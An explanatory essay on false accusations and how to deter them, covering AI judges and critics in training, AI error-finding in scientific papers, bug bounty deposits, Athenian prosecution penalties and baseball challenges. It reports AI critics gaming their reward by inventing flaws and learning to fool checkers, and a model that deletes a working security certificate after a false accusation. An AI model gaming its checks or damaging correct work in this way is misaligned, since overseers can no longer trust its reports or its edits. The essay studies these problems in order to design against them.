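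Telling judges to be more sceptical can also lead them to raise more false alarms. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges looking for outdated documents missed faults because they relied on a record that had gaps. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges went back to the documents and caught most of those faults, but their false alarms returned too. They seemed to switch from trusting the record to trusting their own reading, instead of weighing the two case by case. The result is tentative because it is based on only 24 pairs of documents.

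Agreement among many models doesn't prove that they checked a claim either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to find objections, that unanimously agreed the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### When the respondent believes a false accusation

A false accusation can do harm before any judge rules on it, because the respondent may try to fix something that works. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 recent models on 365 tasks. Each model started with correct work and then received a message blaming it for a later problem. The model had evidence supporting the work but could not look up the fact that would settle the question, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

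Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60%. Recognising the evidence did not always prevent the damage. In one task, an infrastructure manager wrongly blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models kept the certificate and asked its provider to check.

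Models were no more careful with work they had just finished and verified themselves. They were especially vulnerable when the accusation appeared in the project's own files, accepting it and making the damaging change in about 40% of runs.

Mao and colleagues told two of the more vulnerable models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check, and the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. But every accusation in the test was false, so a model that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The rule might also make models slower to fix real faults, which the experiment did not measure.

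## Does checking each accusation separately keep false ones out?

A critic can reach the right verdict on a flawed answer while naming a flaw that does not exist. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had this problem when it trained a critic to grade mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's remedy, meta-verification, which is a second check of only whether the flaws a critic reports exist and justify its verdict.

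### Grading the critique as well as the verdict

DeepSeek's critic, which the team calls a verifier, read a proof, listed any flaws and gave a score. A complete proof should score 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally broken proof 0. If the critic gave a proof a score of $s'$ and mathematicians had already given it $s$, the critic's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

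This rule already discouraged false accusations against sound proofs, because the critic lost reward whenever it gave a complete proof less than 1, but it left a loophole for flawed proofs. Suppose a proof divided by zero in its third step and the experts gave it 0. A critic that also gave it 0 earned the full reward even if it never mentioned the third step and objected instead to the seventh, which was correct.

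DeepSeek closed the loophole in four steps:

1. The team trained a first critic with the rule above.
2. Experts read the critic's reports and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score.
3. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' grades. It read the problem, the proof and the critique, and then graded the critique.
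4. The team trained the critic again, this time multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

The critic that objected to the seventh step would now earn 1 × 0 = 0. If the team had averaged the two numbers instead of multiplying them, the same critic would still have earned half the maximum reward.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the critic had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Experts could have settled this by grading critiques from before and after the training.

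Indirect evidence suggests that the critic became reliable. DeepSeek used it to train a model that writes proofs, and experts found that the model's best proofs completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each of these proofs had passed 64 separate reviews by the model. If each review had an independent 5% chance of raising a false objection, a sound proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time, so the false alarm rate on these proofs was probably much lower than 5%. However, the system had revised and selected proofs until they passed, so the critic might object more often to sound proofs written in another style.

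### Majority votes and shared errors

As the problems became harder, experts needed more time to score each proof, so DeepSeek automated the scoring too. The critic wrote several analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reported a flaw, the system ran several meta-verifications and accepted the analysis if most of them confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis had given it, provided enough accepted analyses agreed on that score. It received a score of 1 if the system accepted no analysis that reported a flaw. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

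In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human scorers completely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

Voting can remove many false accusations. Suppose five independent checkers each wrongly confirm a false flaw 20% of the time. The chance that at least three of them do so is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058,$$

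or about 6%. Real flaws benefit as well. If each checker confirms a real flaw 80% of the time, the majority does so 94% of the time.

But a critic that makes many accusations has more chances to get a false one through. If it makes eight different false accusations against one sound proof, and five checkers vote on each, the chance that at least one gets through is 38%. Requiring two confirmed accusations before marking the proof down reduces the risk of wrongly marking it down to 7%, and requiring three reduces it to about 1%. DeepSeek requires several accepted analyses, which gives this kind of protection.

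All of these figures assume that the checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 15% of false flaws fool all five checkers, perhaps because they all misremember the same theorem, and that each checker wrongly confirms about 6% of the rest. Each checker is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 15% of the time, and adding a hundred more checkers would barely help. Training makes this worse, because a critic rewarded only for confirmed flaws will learn to make more of the accusations that fool every checker.

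Checkers that are copies of one model probably share many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for several AI systems to find. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling models from different companies caught 91, compared with 71 for the best single system. Litvak measured missed flaws, not wrongly confirmed ones, and did not try settings that make a model's answers more varied. Still, the result suggests that five votes from one model are worth much less than five votes from different models. DeepSeek trained a single model both to find flaws and to check them, so its votes may be closer to repeated votes from one model.

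### Accusations that come with proof

Voting is unnecessary if the accuser has to supply something that a program can test. In *RLAC*, a critic that objects to a biography must identify a sentence and the claim in it that is supposedly false. The system first checks that the sentence makes that claim, because without this check the critic could attribute a falsehood to the biography and then refute it. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia and rewards the critic only if the claim is false.

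One test biography was about the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic denied that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the statement that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall.

For computer programs, the critic has to supply an input on which the program fails, and the system runs the program to check. Only about 40% of the trained critic's test inputs exposed a real error. Such a critic would waste a lot of a maintainer's time, but here a computer rejects the bad inputs using little compute, so nobody has to read them.

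The training raised the share of correct facts in longer biographies by the larger of two models from 65% to 89%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed almost six times as many checks. The training depended on reliable checks. When the researchers replaced the check results with random ones, the smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. The system decided whether a program had failed by comparing its output with a reference program's, which an AI model had also written. If the reference program mishandles an unusual input, the system will count a correct program as failing, and a critic could learn to look for such inputs. This doesn't seem to have caused much trouble in the experiment, since reference programs from a different company's model led to almost the same results.

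A bug bounty can similarly demand a working exploit, an input or short program that uses the flaw to do something an attacker shouldn't be able to do. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defense research agency DARPA, awarded points for discovering a vulnerability only if an entrant's system supplied an input that triggered it. Such a requirement brings $q$ in the accuser's rule close to zero for an invented flaw. It can't settle every dispute, because behaviour can be real and reproducible without being a security problem, as the curl maintainers found.

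In debates about a text, a verified quotation plays the role of an exploit. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments with human debaters in which judges saw only the passages of a story that the debaters quoted, as in the study by Arnesen and colleagues. The judges did significantly better after hearing two opposed debaters than after hearing one adviser who had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. In Google DeepMind's experiments with AI judges, debate also beat this kind of adviser on questions with no text to quote. But on those questions, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

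Verifying a quotation shows only that the words appear in the text. If an accuser quotes a character's confession, the respondent may have to rebut it by quoting a later chapter in which the character admits to lying.

A critic may also skip a check that is optional. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that review scientific papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, the team's own system, has to read them before it objects to a citation. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of the planted citation errors and Claude Code caught 27%. The requirement brought no advantage on machine-learning papers, possibly because the models already knew that literature better.

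### Planted flaws and sound controls

A developer who wants to know how often a critic is wrong needs test items whose flaws are already known. The developer can measure the critic's recall on items with planted flaws and its false alarm rate on sound items, then use both rates to predict its precision on real work, where flaws may be much rarer than in the test.

Litvak's test contained no sound items, so it can't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody has checked whether the other comments describe real weaknesses in the original papers or invented ones. The planted flaws need checking as well. *FLAWS* (2025), another test of this kind, inspected errors that AI models had inserted into 20 papers and found them valid in 19.

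Sound items are harder to obtain, because nobody can certify that a research paper contains no mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, ranging from a changed sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. They also gave the reviewers unaltered copies, but these could already contain mistakes, so the team had to judge each objection separately, using AI models, computer algebra and short programs.

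For most of the twelve systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. Zubeldia and colleagues call this share the "false-positive rate", but it reflects the critic's precision rather than its false alarm rate. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among those from the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general problems such as internal contradictions.

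The team judged the mathematical objections with the same module Skepthical had used to check the papers' mathematics, so a mistake in the module could produce a false objection and then confirm it. Skepthical's rates of false objections, 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning, may therefore be too low. The very high figure for false mathematical objections to machine-learning papers may also include true objections that the module wrongly rejected. A person checked the AI verdicts for only one paper, and only on whether reviewers had found the planted errors.

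Another way to build a test is to collect papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) did this with 83 papers containing 91 known errors, and counted every other objection as false. This can greatly understate precision. A critic that found five real errors in every paper, including all the known ones, would score only 22%.

### AI searches for errors in published papers

Scientific papers are a demanding test for these methods because many contain real errors, but few of those errors are easy to demonstrate. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and numbers that differ between text and table. One copy of the model reported mistakes, and a second reviewed each report and removed those it judged false.

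The researchers then checked all 316 remaining reports from 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. About one in six accusations was therefore false even after a separate check. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so if the same precision held for all 2,500 papers, it made almost 2,000 false accusations along with nearly 10,000 true ones. The actual numbers could be higher or lower because the 60 papers were not a random sample, and each had at least one mistake the system considered potentially serious. The researchers also did the checking themselves, and no outside group repeated it.

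Some false reports had simple causes. The software that turned pages into text dropped a square root from a correct formula, and the model reported the formula as wrong. In another paper, the model misread the indentation of an algorithm and matched an "else" to the wrong condition. A second model reading the same damaged text can easily confirm such a mistake, but a person who opens the original page will see it at once.

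*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports better results from a smaller search. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, asked AI to check a few dozen papers in fields he knew, including one of his own. It reported a mistake in each of five papers, and all five mistakes were real. Five successes are compatible with a true precision of little more than 50%, but the AI clearly behaved differently from the GPT-5 system, which reported a problem in 99% of papers.

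AI systems have also become better at finding known errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that the best earlier result was catching 21% of mistakes in equations and proofs, and estimates that a single request to a newer model would have caught more than half. The test used mathematics and computer science papers that their authors had later corrected or retracted. It measured recall, so it doesn't show how many false accusations came with the extra errors found.

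False accusations can spread when they are made public before experts have checked them. For example, a much-shared audit from November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 and claimed to have found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. In *In defense of astrophysics*, the computer scientist Durrett (2026) points out that the audit covered about 50,000 papers but examined only 659 in detail. Durrett asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims, and concluded that many of the supposed errors were mistakes by the AI.

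The first alleged error was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He had co-written a paper criticizing that claim, so he had no obvious reason to protect it. His review covered too few alleged errors to estimate the audit's precision, but it shows how a critic can turn a disagreement about emphasis into an accusation of error.

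### Real flaws that are hard to prove

A strict demand for proof also keeps out some true accusations. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven planted errors, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure taken. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the paper had left out unfavourable results. But the reviewer couldn't prove this by pointing to a false sentence or running a test, so a critic rewarded only for proven flaws would learn not to raise such questions.

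Requiring proof can also make honest accusations unprofitable. In the earlier example, an honest accuser spent 400 to find a real flaw and made an average profit of 500. If building a working exploit costs another 600, the accuser loses 100 on average and is better off keeping quiet. The flaw remains, and someone who wants to attack the software may be willing to spend the 600. A bounty could avoid this by accepting cheaper evidence for flaws that are expensive to exploit, but then someone has to judge that evidence.

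Some disagreements are about what standard the work has to meet. Under DeepSeek's instructions, a proof can't get full marks if it relies on a published result without proving it, so pointing out that a proof does this counts as a true accusation. Most journal referees would reject the same objection, because mathematicians routinely cite theorems. A meta-verifier can check whether a critique follows the chosen standard, but not whether the standard is right.

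Judgments of seriousness are also hard to check. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the AI system considered 76 potentially serious and the human reviewers 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The reviewers also disagreed with each other. A system that gives larger rewards for reporting serious flaws would need a way to settle these disputes, even when everyone accepts that the mistake is real.

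### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier can make mistakes, and so can any model added to check it. Extra checks are useful only if each is easier than the one before. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. This is plausible when a critique points to a particular line of a proof, but less so when it says that a whole argument lacks rigour, because the checker then has to go through the entire argument again.

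The meta-verifier's training had a loophole much like the critic's. It rewarded the meta-verifier for matching the experts' grades, whether or not its written reasons were correct. This did less harm because DeepSeek used only the meta-verifier's grade to train the critic, but the written reasons could still mislead someone who relied on them to understand a rejected accusation.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) shows how hard it is to check accusations when most are accurate. It looks for factual errors in reviewers' comments by testing each premise separately. For instance, if a reviewer complains that a paper never summarises its findings, the system checks whether the paper contains a summary. In one set of reviews, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. The 5% of comments that *PremiseCheck* found most suspicious were two to three times as likely to contain one as the average comment, so roughly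 10% to 14% of them did, and most of the system's accusations against reviewers were false.

Checking each accusation separately can still help a person decide where to look. With this method, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper would uncover an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% when a model judged each comment as a whole. But a conference that automatically deleted every suspicious comment would remove many more accurate comments than mistaken ones.

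A developer can test a checker by having experts examine a random sample of the accusations it accepts, and keeping their answers out of the critic's training. If 95 of 100 accepted accusations hold up, the checker's precision, the share of all accepted accusations that are true, is probably between 89% and 98%. If the critic later learns to exploit the checker, the precision measured by the experts will fall even while the checker's own grades keep rising. The experts also need a sample of rejected accusations, because a checker that rejects almost everything can have high precision and still miss most real flaws.

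## What should a rejected accusation cost the accuser?

An accuser who loses nothing when the judge rejects a false accusation can keep sending more, and even a careful judge has to check each one. A penalty for rejected accusations discourages this. But judges also reject some honest accusations, so too high a penalty will silence people who have found real flaws.

### How large should the penalty be?

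Suppose first that the judge never makes a mistake, and let $p$ be the accuser's own estimate of the chance that the flaw is real. The chance of acceptance is then also $p$. With reward $B$, cost $c$ and penalty $F$, as before, reporting is worthwhile when

$$p \ge \frac{F+c}{B+F}.$$

To set the bar at a probability $t$, choose

$$F = \frac{tB-c}{1-t}.$$

If the reward is $1,000 and a report takes $50 worth of work, then without a penalty the accuser breaks even when the flaw has a 5% chance of being real. A $900 penalty for a rejected accusation raises that break-even chance to 50%. Raising it to 75% takes a $2,800 penalty, and raising it to 90% takes $8,500.

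Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for testing language models. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a wrong answer should lose $t/(1-t)$ points, and the instructions should state the threshold $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

A bar of 50% is often too high. If checking a report costs a company $300 and a real flaw is worth $3,000 to it after paying the reward, the company should want every report with at least a 10% chance of being true. A penalty of about $56 is enough to discourage reports less likely to be true than that.

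### When the judge makes mistakes

Now let the judge accept true accusations with probability $a$ and false ones with probability $b$. Accusers who know whether a flaw is real will report the real ones and invent none if

$$b < \frac{F+c}{B+F} < a.$$

The fraction in the middle is the chance of acceptance at which an accusation breaks even. It is $c/B$ when there is no penalty and approaches 1 as the penalty grows. If $a$ is greater than $b$, and true accusations would be worth making without a penalty, then some penalty stops the false accusations but not the true ones. If $a$ is no greater than $b$, any penalty large enough to stop the false accusations also stops the true ones.

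Suppose the judge accepts 70% of true accusations and the penalty for a rejected accusation is $900. A true accusation then earns $380 on average. An accusation the accuser knows is false loses $570 on average if the judge accepts 20% of them, but earns $190 if the judge accepts 60%. At 60%, a penalty between $1,375 and about $2,167 would make false accusations unprofitable while keeping true ones profitable. At 65%, the range narrows to $1,714 to $2,167. At 70%, no penalty works, because a penalty can deter only the false accusations if the judge accepts them less often than true ones.

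These figures assume that true and false accusations cost the same to make, but in the earlier example, finding a real flaw cost 400 and inventing one cost 10. The judge accepted 90% of real flaws and 60% of invented ones. With a penalty of 1,500 for each rejected accusation, inventing a flaw loses 10 on average, while finding a real one still earns 350. But honest accusers who face the tired judge lose money even without a penalty, and a penalty increases their losses.

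Penalties also fail to deter the most convincing false accusations. With the $900 penalty, an accusation breaks even at a 50% chance of acceptance. An accuser who can predict the judge's decisions will stop making false accusations that usually fail and keep making those that usually succeed. There will be fewer false accusations, but a larger share of them will fool the judge.

### Fees, bonds and other ways to charge

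| Instrument | What it deters | Who may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee, never refunded | Large numbers of long shots | People with small rewards to gain, even if they are sure |
| Bond, lost on rejection | Accusations the judge will probably reject | People with little money or hard-to-prove claims |
| Negative marks | Guesses by anyone who needs a good score | Cautious people and beginners |
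| Reputation and bans | Repeated false accusations under one name | Newcomers, if only people with a record get a hearing |
| Limited number of challenges | Weak or trivial challenges | People who have used up their allowance |

The difference between a fee and a bond matters most to accurate accusers. With a perfect judge and the same $1,000 reward, a $450 fee and a $900 bond both discourage anyone who is less than 50% sure. Someone who is certain of the flaw still pays the $450 fee but gets the whole $900 bond back. The difference is small for long shots. If a report has a 1% chance of success and takes almost no work, a fee or bond of slightly more than $10 makes it unprofitable.

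A bond requires the accuser to have the money in advance. The judge can instead impose a fine after rejecting the accusation, but may be unable to collect it from someone who is poor or anonymous.

### The Athenian rule

Ancient Athens had no public prosecutor for most crimes. Any citizen could bring a public case, and a large jury decided it by vote. *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* (Harris, 1999) describes the penalty for winning less than a fifth of the votes. The prosecutor was fined 1,000 drachmas, well over a year's wages for a labourer, and lost the right to bring certain public charges.

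On a jury of 501, a prosecutor needed 251 votes to win but only 101 to avoid the penalty. Someone who lost with 150 votes paid nothing, so the rule protected many people who had a reasonable case. Penalizing only lopsided rejections can make a penalty much less harmful to honest accusers. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 30% of true accusations and 80% of known falsehoods. Suppose a $900 penalty applies only to lopsided rejections, which make up a tenth of the rejections of true accusations and half of the rejections of false ones. The average penalty for a true accusation then falls from $270 to $27, while a known falsehood still loses the accuser $210 on average. The rule depends on juries being more divided about the true accusations they reject than about the false ones they reject.

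It also left room for plausible falsehoods. The Center for Hellenic Studies' *Discussion Series* notes that bringing an obviously ridiculous suit was dangerous, but bringing a somewhat plausible one was presumably less so, because the prosecutor needed only a fifth of the votes to avoid the penalty.

The same penalty applied to prosecutors who brought a charge and then failed to pursue it. Euctemon, for example, lost his right to prosecute after he accused the orator Demosthenes of desertion and did not follow through. This rule made it harder to file a case just to frighten the defendant into paying. The American Rule 11, by contrast, lets lawyers avoid sanctions by withdrawing a challenged filing.

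Someone else could still pay the prosecutor to take the risk. Andocides, a politician defending himself in court, said his rival Callias had paid a man 1,000 drachmas to bring a charge against him. The payment equaled the fine, but it didn't make up for losing the right to prosecute.

In private suits over more than 1,000 drachmas, each side deposited 30 drachmas, and the loser reimbursed the winner. In some private suits, a plaintiff who lost also paid a sixth of the amount claimed. A penalty that grows with the claim discourages people from inflating it.

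Historians disagree about how severe the penalty for prosecutors in public cases was in practice. Mogens Herman Hansen counted at least fifteen cases in which a prosecutor withdrew a public action without punishment, and only four in which one suffered the full penalty. Harris replies that several of the fifteen are too vague to count, and that in others the prosecutor never withdrew. *Withdrawing Graphai in Ancient Athens* (Wallace) reports that most scholars think failed prosecutors lost only the right to bring the same type of case again. *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* (Harris 2019) argues that they lost the right to bring any public case. Much of the evidence comes from courtroom speeches by people who had reasons to exaggerate, and it can't show how many false or true accusations the penalty prevented.

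Athens exempted some accusers. The orator Isaeus, in *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus* (translated 1927), says that people who denounced someone to the archon, a senior official, paid no court fees and risked no fine even if they won no votes. This procedure protected heiresses and orphans, who could not easily go to court themselves. When accusers gain nothing personally, even a moderate penalty can leave a victim with no one to speak up.

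### Deposits on bug reports

The curl maintainers thought charging for reports was too hostile, but Decred, a cryptocurrency project, eventually decided to do it. Decred's *Program Delays* (2026) said in April that reports had increased tenfold in a year and the backlog was 7 to 10 days, but the valid reports were still worth the trouble. By mid-May they no longer were, and Decred announced a pause in *Bounty Program Hiatus* (2026) because, it said, reports were becoming longer and worse.

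Decred's bug bounty reopened on July 14 with a deposit of $5 per report (*Bounty Program Resumes*, 2026). Decred returns the deposit if the report describes a valid vulnerability, and may return it after a rejection if the reporter acted in good faith and followed the rules. There are no published figures yet on whether the deposit has reduced the number of false reports.

Under the penalty formula, if the reward is $1,000 and the report takes no work, a $5 deposit deters only people with less than a 0.5% chance of success. It may still stop someone from sending hundreds of unchecked reports, since 1,000 of them would require $5,000 in deposits. Newcomers, honest ones included, also have to obtain Decred's own currency to pay the deposit, which may put them off more than the $5 does.

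The Ethereum Foundation, which supports another cryptocurrency, charges a fee instead. Accusers must permanently destroy a small amount of the currency before submitting a report, and they get no refund even if the report is valid. The foundation also discards any report without a working demonstration of the flaw. Its submission form mentions a large increase in reports. Most of the bugs reported by the foundation's own AI agents turned out not to be real, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026).

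Destroying the fee means nobody profits from rejecting a report. In many bounties the respondent is also the judge, and a respondent who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject true accusations. With a $5 deposit, this incentive hardly matters, but with a $900 deposit it could be a serious problem, and a dishonest company could set up a bounty just to collect deposits.

One possible solution is to give forfeited deposits to charity, as a commenter suggests under the programmer Bram Cohen's post *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. The same commenter describes a security competition in which the judges went through hundreds of reports and found only a few valid issues. The commenter adds that requiring a demonstration doesn't always help, because people who don't check an AI-written report won't check an AI-written demonstration either.

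### From money to reputation in audit contests

Sherlock, a company that organises security reviews of blockchain software, has tried several kinds of penalty. In its audit contests, many researchers examined the same code and shared a prize for the flaws they found. *Potential judging setup*, an early planning note, suggested that each competitor might have to deposit 20 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit, so that people would have something to lose. Sherlock later charged a penalty in USDC for invalid reports, then replaced it with two conditions for receiving any prize money:

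- A researcher had to submit at least two valid reports over the lifetime of the account.
- At least 20% of the researcher's reports had to be valid.

Sherlock withheld prize money from anyone who didn't meet both conditions and paid it once they did. This rule was easier on people without savings, but it allowed four false accusations for every true one. Someone with 10 valid reports out of 20 could send another 30 invalid ones without losing any money. The judges would still have to read them, and Sherlock says it was receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest.

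The first condition was meant to stop people from opening many accounts and sending one guess from each. If each guess has a 5% chance of being valid, an account that sends ten has only about a 9% chance of qualifying for payment. But a beginner who finds one real flaw also isn't paid until they find another. Reputation systems generally have this problem. When new accounts start with full credit, as pen names did in Mitts's study, people can escape a bad record by opening another account, but starting them with none penalizes honest newcomers for other people's false accusations.

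Sherlock also replaced money with reputation as the stake in disputes over a judge's verdict. One participant staked 52 USDC on an appeal that Sherlock rejected. Later rules instead deducted two points of "signal", a score that determined how much influence someone had in judging other people's reports.

Sherlock also paid people to recognise false accusations. About 8% of the prize money went to researchers who judged reports correctly, which included voting to reject invalid ones. But this created another way to profit from false accusations, because someone could submit nonsense and then vote to reject it. Sherlock's rules therefore excluded a researcher's own reports from the judging rewards if the researcher didn't qualify for prize money. Sherlock has since replaced the contests with a service called Audit Engine.

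### Bonds in blockchain disputes

Appeals cost more in Sherlock's bug bounties than in its contests. A Sherlock employee decides first, and the company admits that this judge may be biased, because Sherlock earns money only when a bounty pays out. Either side can then pay $1,000 to appeal to a committee, and about $15,000 more to appeal to UMA's Optimistic Oracle, a blockchain system that also settles disputed bets on Polymarket.

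If the $15,000 isn't refunded, a researcher who disputes a $20,000 payment needs at least a 75% chance of winning to make the final appeal worthwhile. For a $1 million payment, a 1.5% chance is enough. A fixed charge therefore stops strong appeals over small amounts while allowing weak ones over large amounts.

Some blockchain systems accept a claim automatically unless someone challenges it, and require both the person making the claim and the challenger to post a bond. Suppose the two bonds are equal and the winner takes the loser's. A challenger with bond $D$ and chance of winning $q$ gains on average

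$$qD - (1-q)D - c,$$

which is positive only if $q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2D}$. A larger bond makes the challenger's work relatively less important, so the bar falls towards 50% and never goes below it. This differs from the earlier formula, where a larger penalty always raised the bar, because here the possible gain grows along with the possible loss. Doubling a large bond therefore does little to improve the quality of challenges, but it excludes everyone who can't raise the money.

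### Two challenges per baseball team

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a zone over home plate and a ball if it didn't. Starting with the 2026 season, Major League Baseball let players challenge these calls and have a camera-based system decide. Each team got two challenges per game and lost one only if the system confirmed the umpire's call, according to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026).

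A team that fails a challenge loses the opportunity to correct a later mistake. If that opportunity is worth $V$ and overturning the current call is worth $G$, a challenge is worthwhile when its probability of success exceeds $V/(G+V)$. This is the earlier rule with the lost opportunity as the penalty. Players should therefore be careful early in the game and when little is at stake, but take more risks on important pitches. An unused challenge is worthless after the last pitch, so any chance of success justifies a challenge on that pitch.

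According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players challenged 10,557 calls that season, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 of them. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Some teams had planned to forbid their pitchers to challenge, which makes sense when teammates share an allowance of challenges.

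Success rates were also lower later in the game. In the 2025 preseason trial, players won 60% of their challenges in the first three innings, 51% in the next three, 43% in the seventh and eighth, and 46% in the ninth. This roughly fits the rule, since an unused challenge loses value as the game goes on. But teams often replace players during preseason games, so the later challengers may also have been less skilled.

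A smaller allowance also means fewer corrections. In minor-league tests, games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team had three and 3.9 when each had two. If about half of the extra challenges would have succeeded, the stricter limit left roughly one more wrong call per game uncorrected.

The system works well in baseball because the judge is fast and almost always right. Challenges averaged 13.8 seconds during the trial. Teams also can't get more challenges by changing their names. In an open bug bounty, anyone who used up an allowance could open another account, so a limit would need a way to verify identities.

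### When honest accusers stay silent

A penalty affects people with little money more than you would expect from the averages. In the earlier example, with a $900 penalty, a true accusation earned $380 on average, but the accuser had a 30% chance of losing the $900 and $50 worth of work. Someone with $500 in savings can't post the bond, and someone with $1,000 might reasonably decide not to risk it, even with good evidence.

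Weak evidence can also point to a serious flaw. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge has a dangerous crack. A 50% bar would discourage the report, even though an inspection would be worthwhile. The respondent could set a lower bar for more serious flaws, but then accusers would have a reason to exaggerate how serious a flaw is, as many bug reporters already do.

Whistleblowers also risk punishment by their employers. Their accusations often depend on documents that the employer holds, so a court may reject a true one. The model of Buccirossi and colleagues includes both problems and implies that reward programmes need reasonably accurate courts. In their summary, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo conclude that these programmes are not viable where courts are imprecise, protection for whistleblowers is poor or sanctions for false reports are mild. This agrees with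 the condition that $a$ must exceed $b$, and it means that a country can't make up for unreliable courts simply by offering larger rewards.

People disagree less about whether rewards have caused many false reports in practice. The National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for reward programmes, says there is no evidence that they have. That is an advocate's claim, but it fits what Buccirossi and colleagues observed about American programmes. Those programmes also punish false reports, so their record doesn't show what would happen without penalties.

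One alternative is to penalise only accusations that a second inquiry finds to be deliberately false. Suppose it catches a quarter of rejected deliberate falsehoods and wrongly condemns 2% of rejected true accusations. A $3,600 fine would then deter deliberate falsehoods as strongly as a $900 penalty for every rejection, while someone making a true accusation would lose about $22 on average instead of $270. But people who never check their claims would be hard to punish, because they may sincerely believe what they say. The second inquiry also takes more of the judge's time.

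When accusers report because the law requires it, lowering the penalty for not reporting may be simpler. Takáts, who studied the large number of suspicious-transaction reports from American banks, suggested combining smaller fines for failing to report with a fee for each report.

### Penalties for AI critics

Many of these objections don't apply to an AI critic in training. A developer can subtract reward without asking the critic for a deposit, and the critic can't change its name or decide it is too poor to take the risk. But the judge's mistakes matter more, because training reinforces any kind of false accusation that succeeds more often than the break-even rate.

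DeepSeek and Google DeepMind have tested rewarding critics for correct verdicts, including approval of sound answers, but the rewards relied on expert scores or known answers.

The paper on the Qwen experiment proposes a penalty for spurious critiques but does not test it. If the Llama judge decided which critiques were spurious, the penalty might punish honest critics who failed to persuade it and spare dishonest ones who succeeded.

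The penalty could also fail because RL often compares a critic's attempts at judging the same answer. If every attempt objects to a correct answer, training still favours the objection that wins the most votes, even after a penalty for rejection. The penalty helps only if at least one attempt approves the answer and earns more than the objections do. DeepMind's critic rarely conceded by the end of training, so a developer would have to introduce the penalty early or ensure that each set of attempts includes some approvals.

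A developer without an answer key could instead reward the critic for approving an answer that the judge then accepts. Suppose a successful objection earns one point and a successful approval earns half a point. If the judge accepts 90% of the answers the critic approves, correct or not, an approval earns 0.45 points on average. If true objections succeed 70% of the time and false ones 30%, the critic does best by objecting only to real flaws. But if false objections succeed 60% of the time, it does best by objecting to every answer. Raising the reward for approval to a full point doesn't fix this, because the critic would then approve every answer, even the flawed ones.

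Random expert checks might be more reliable. If experts examine 5% of a critic's objections and always recognise false ones, a 20-point penalty for each one they find averages one point per false objection. Honest critics would lose nothing, even when they failed to convince the ordinary judge. However, rare and large penalties make learning less stable, and experts may be unable to recognise false objections on the hardest problems, where a developer most needs the critic.
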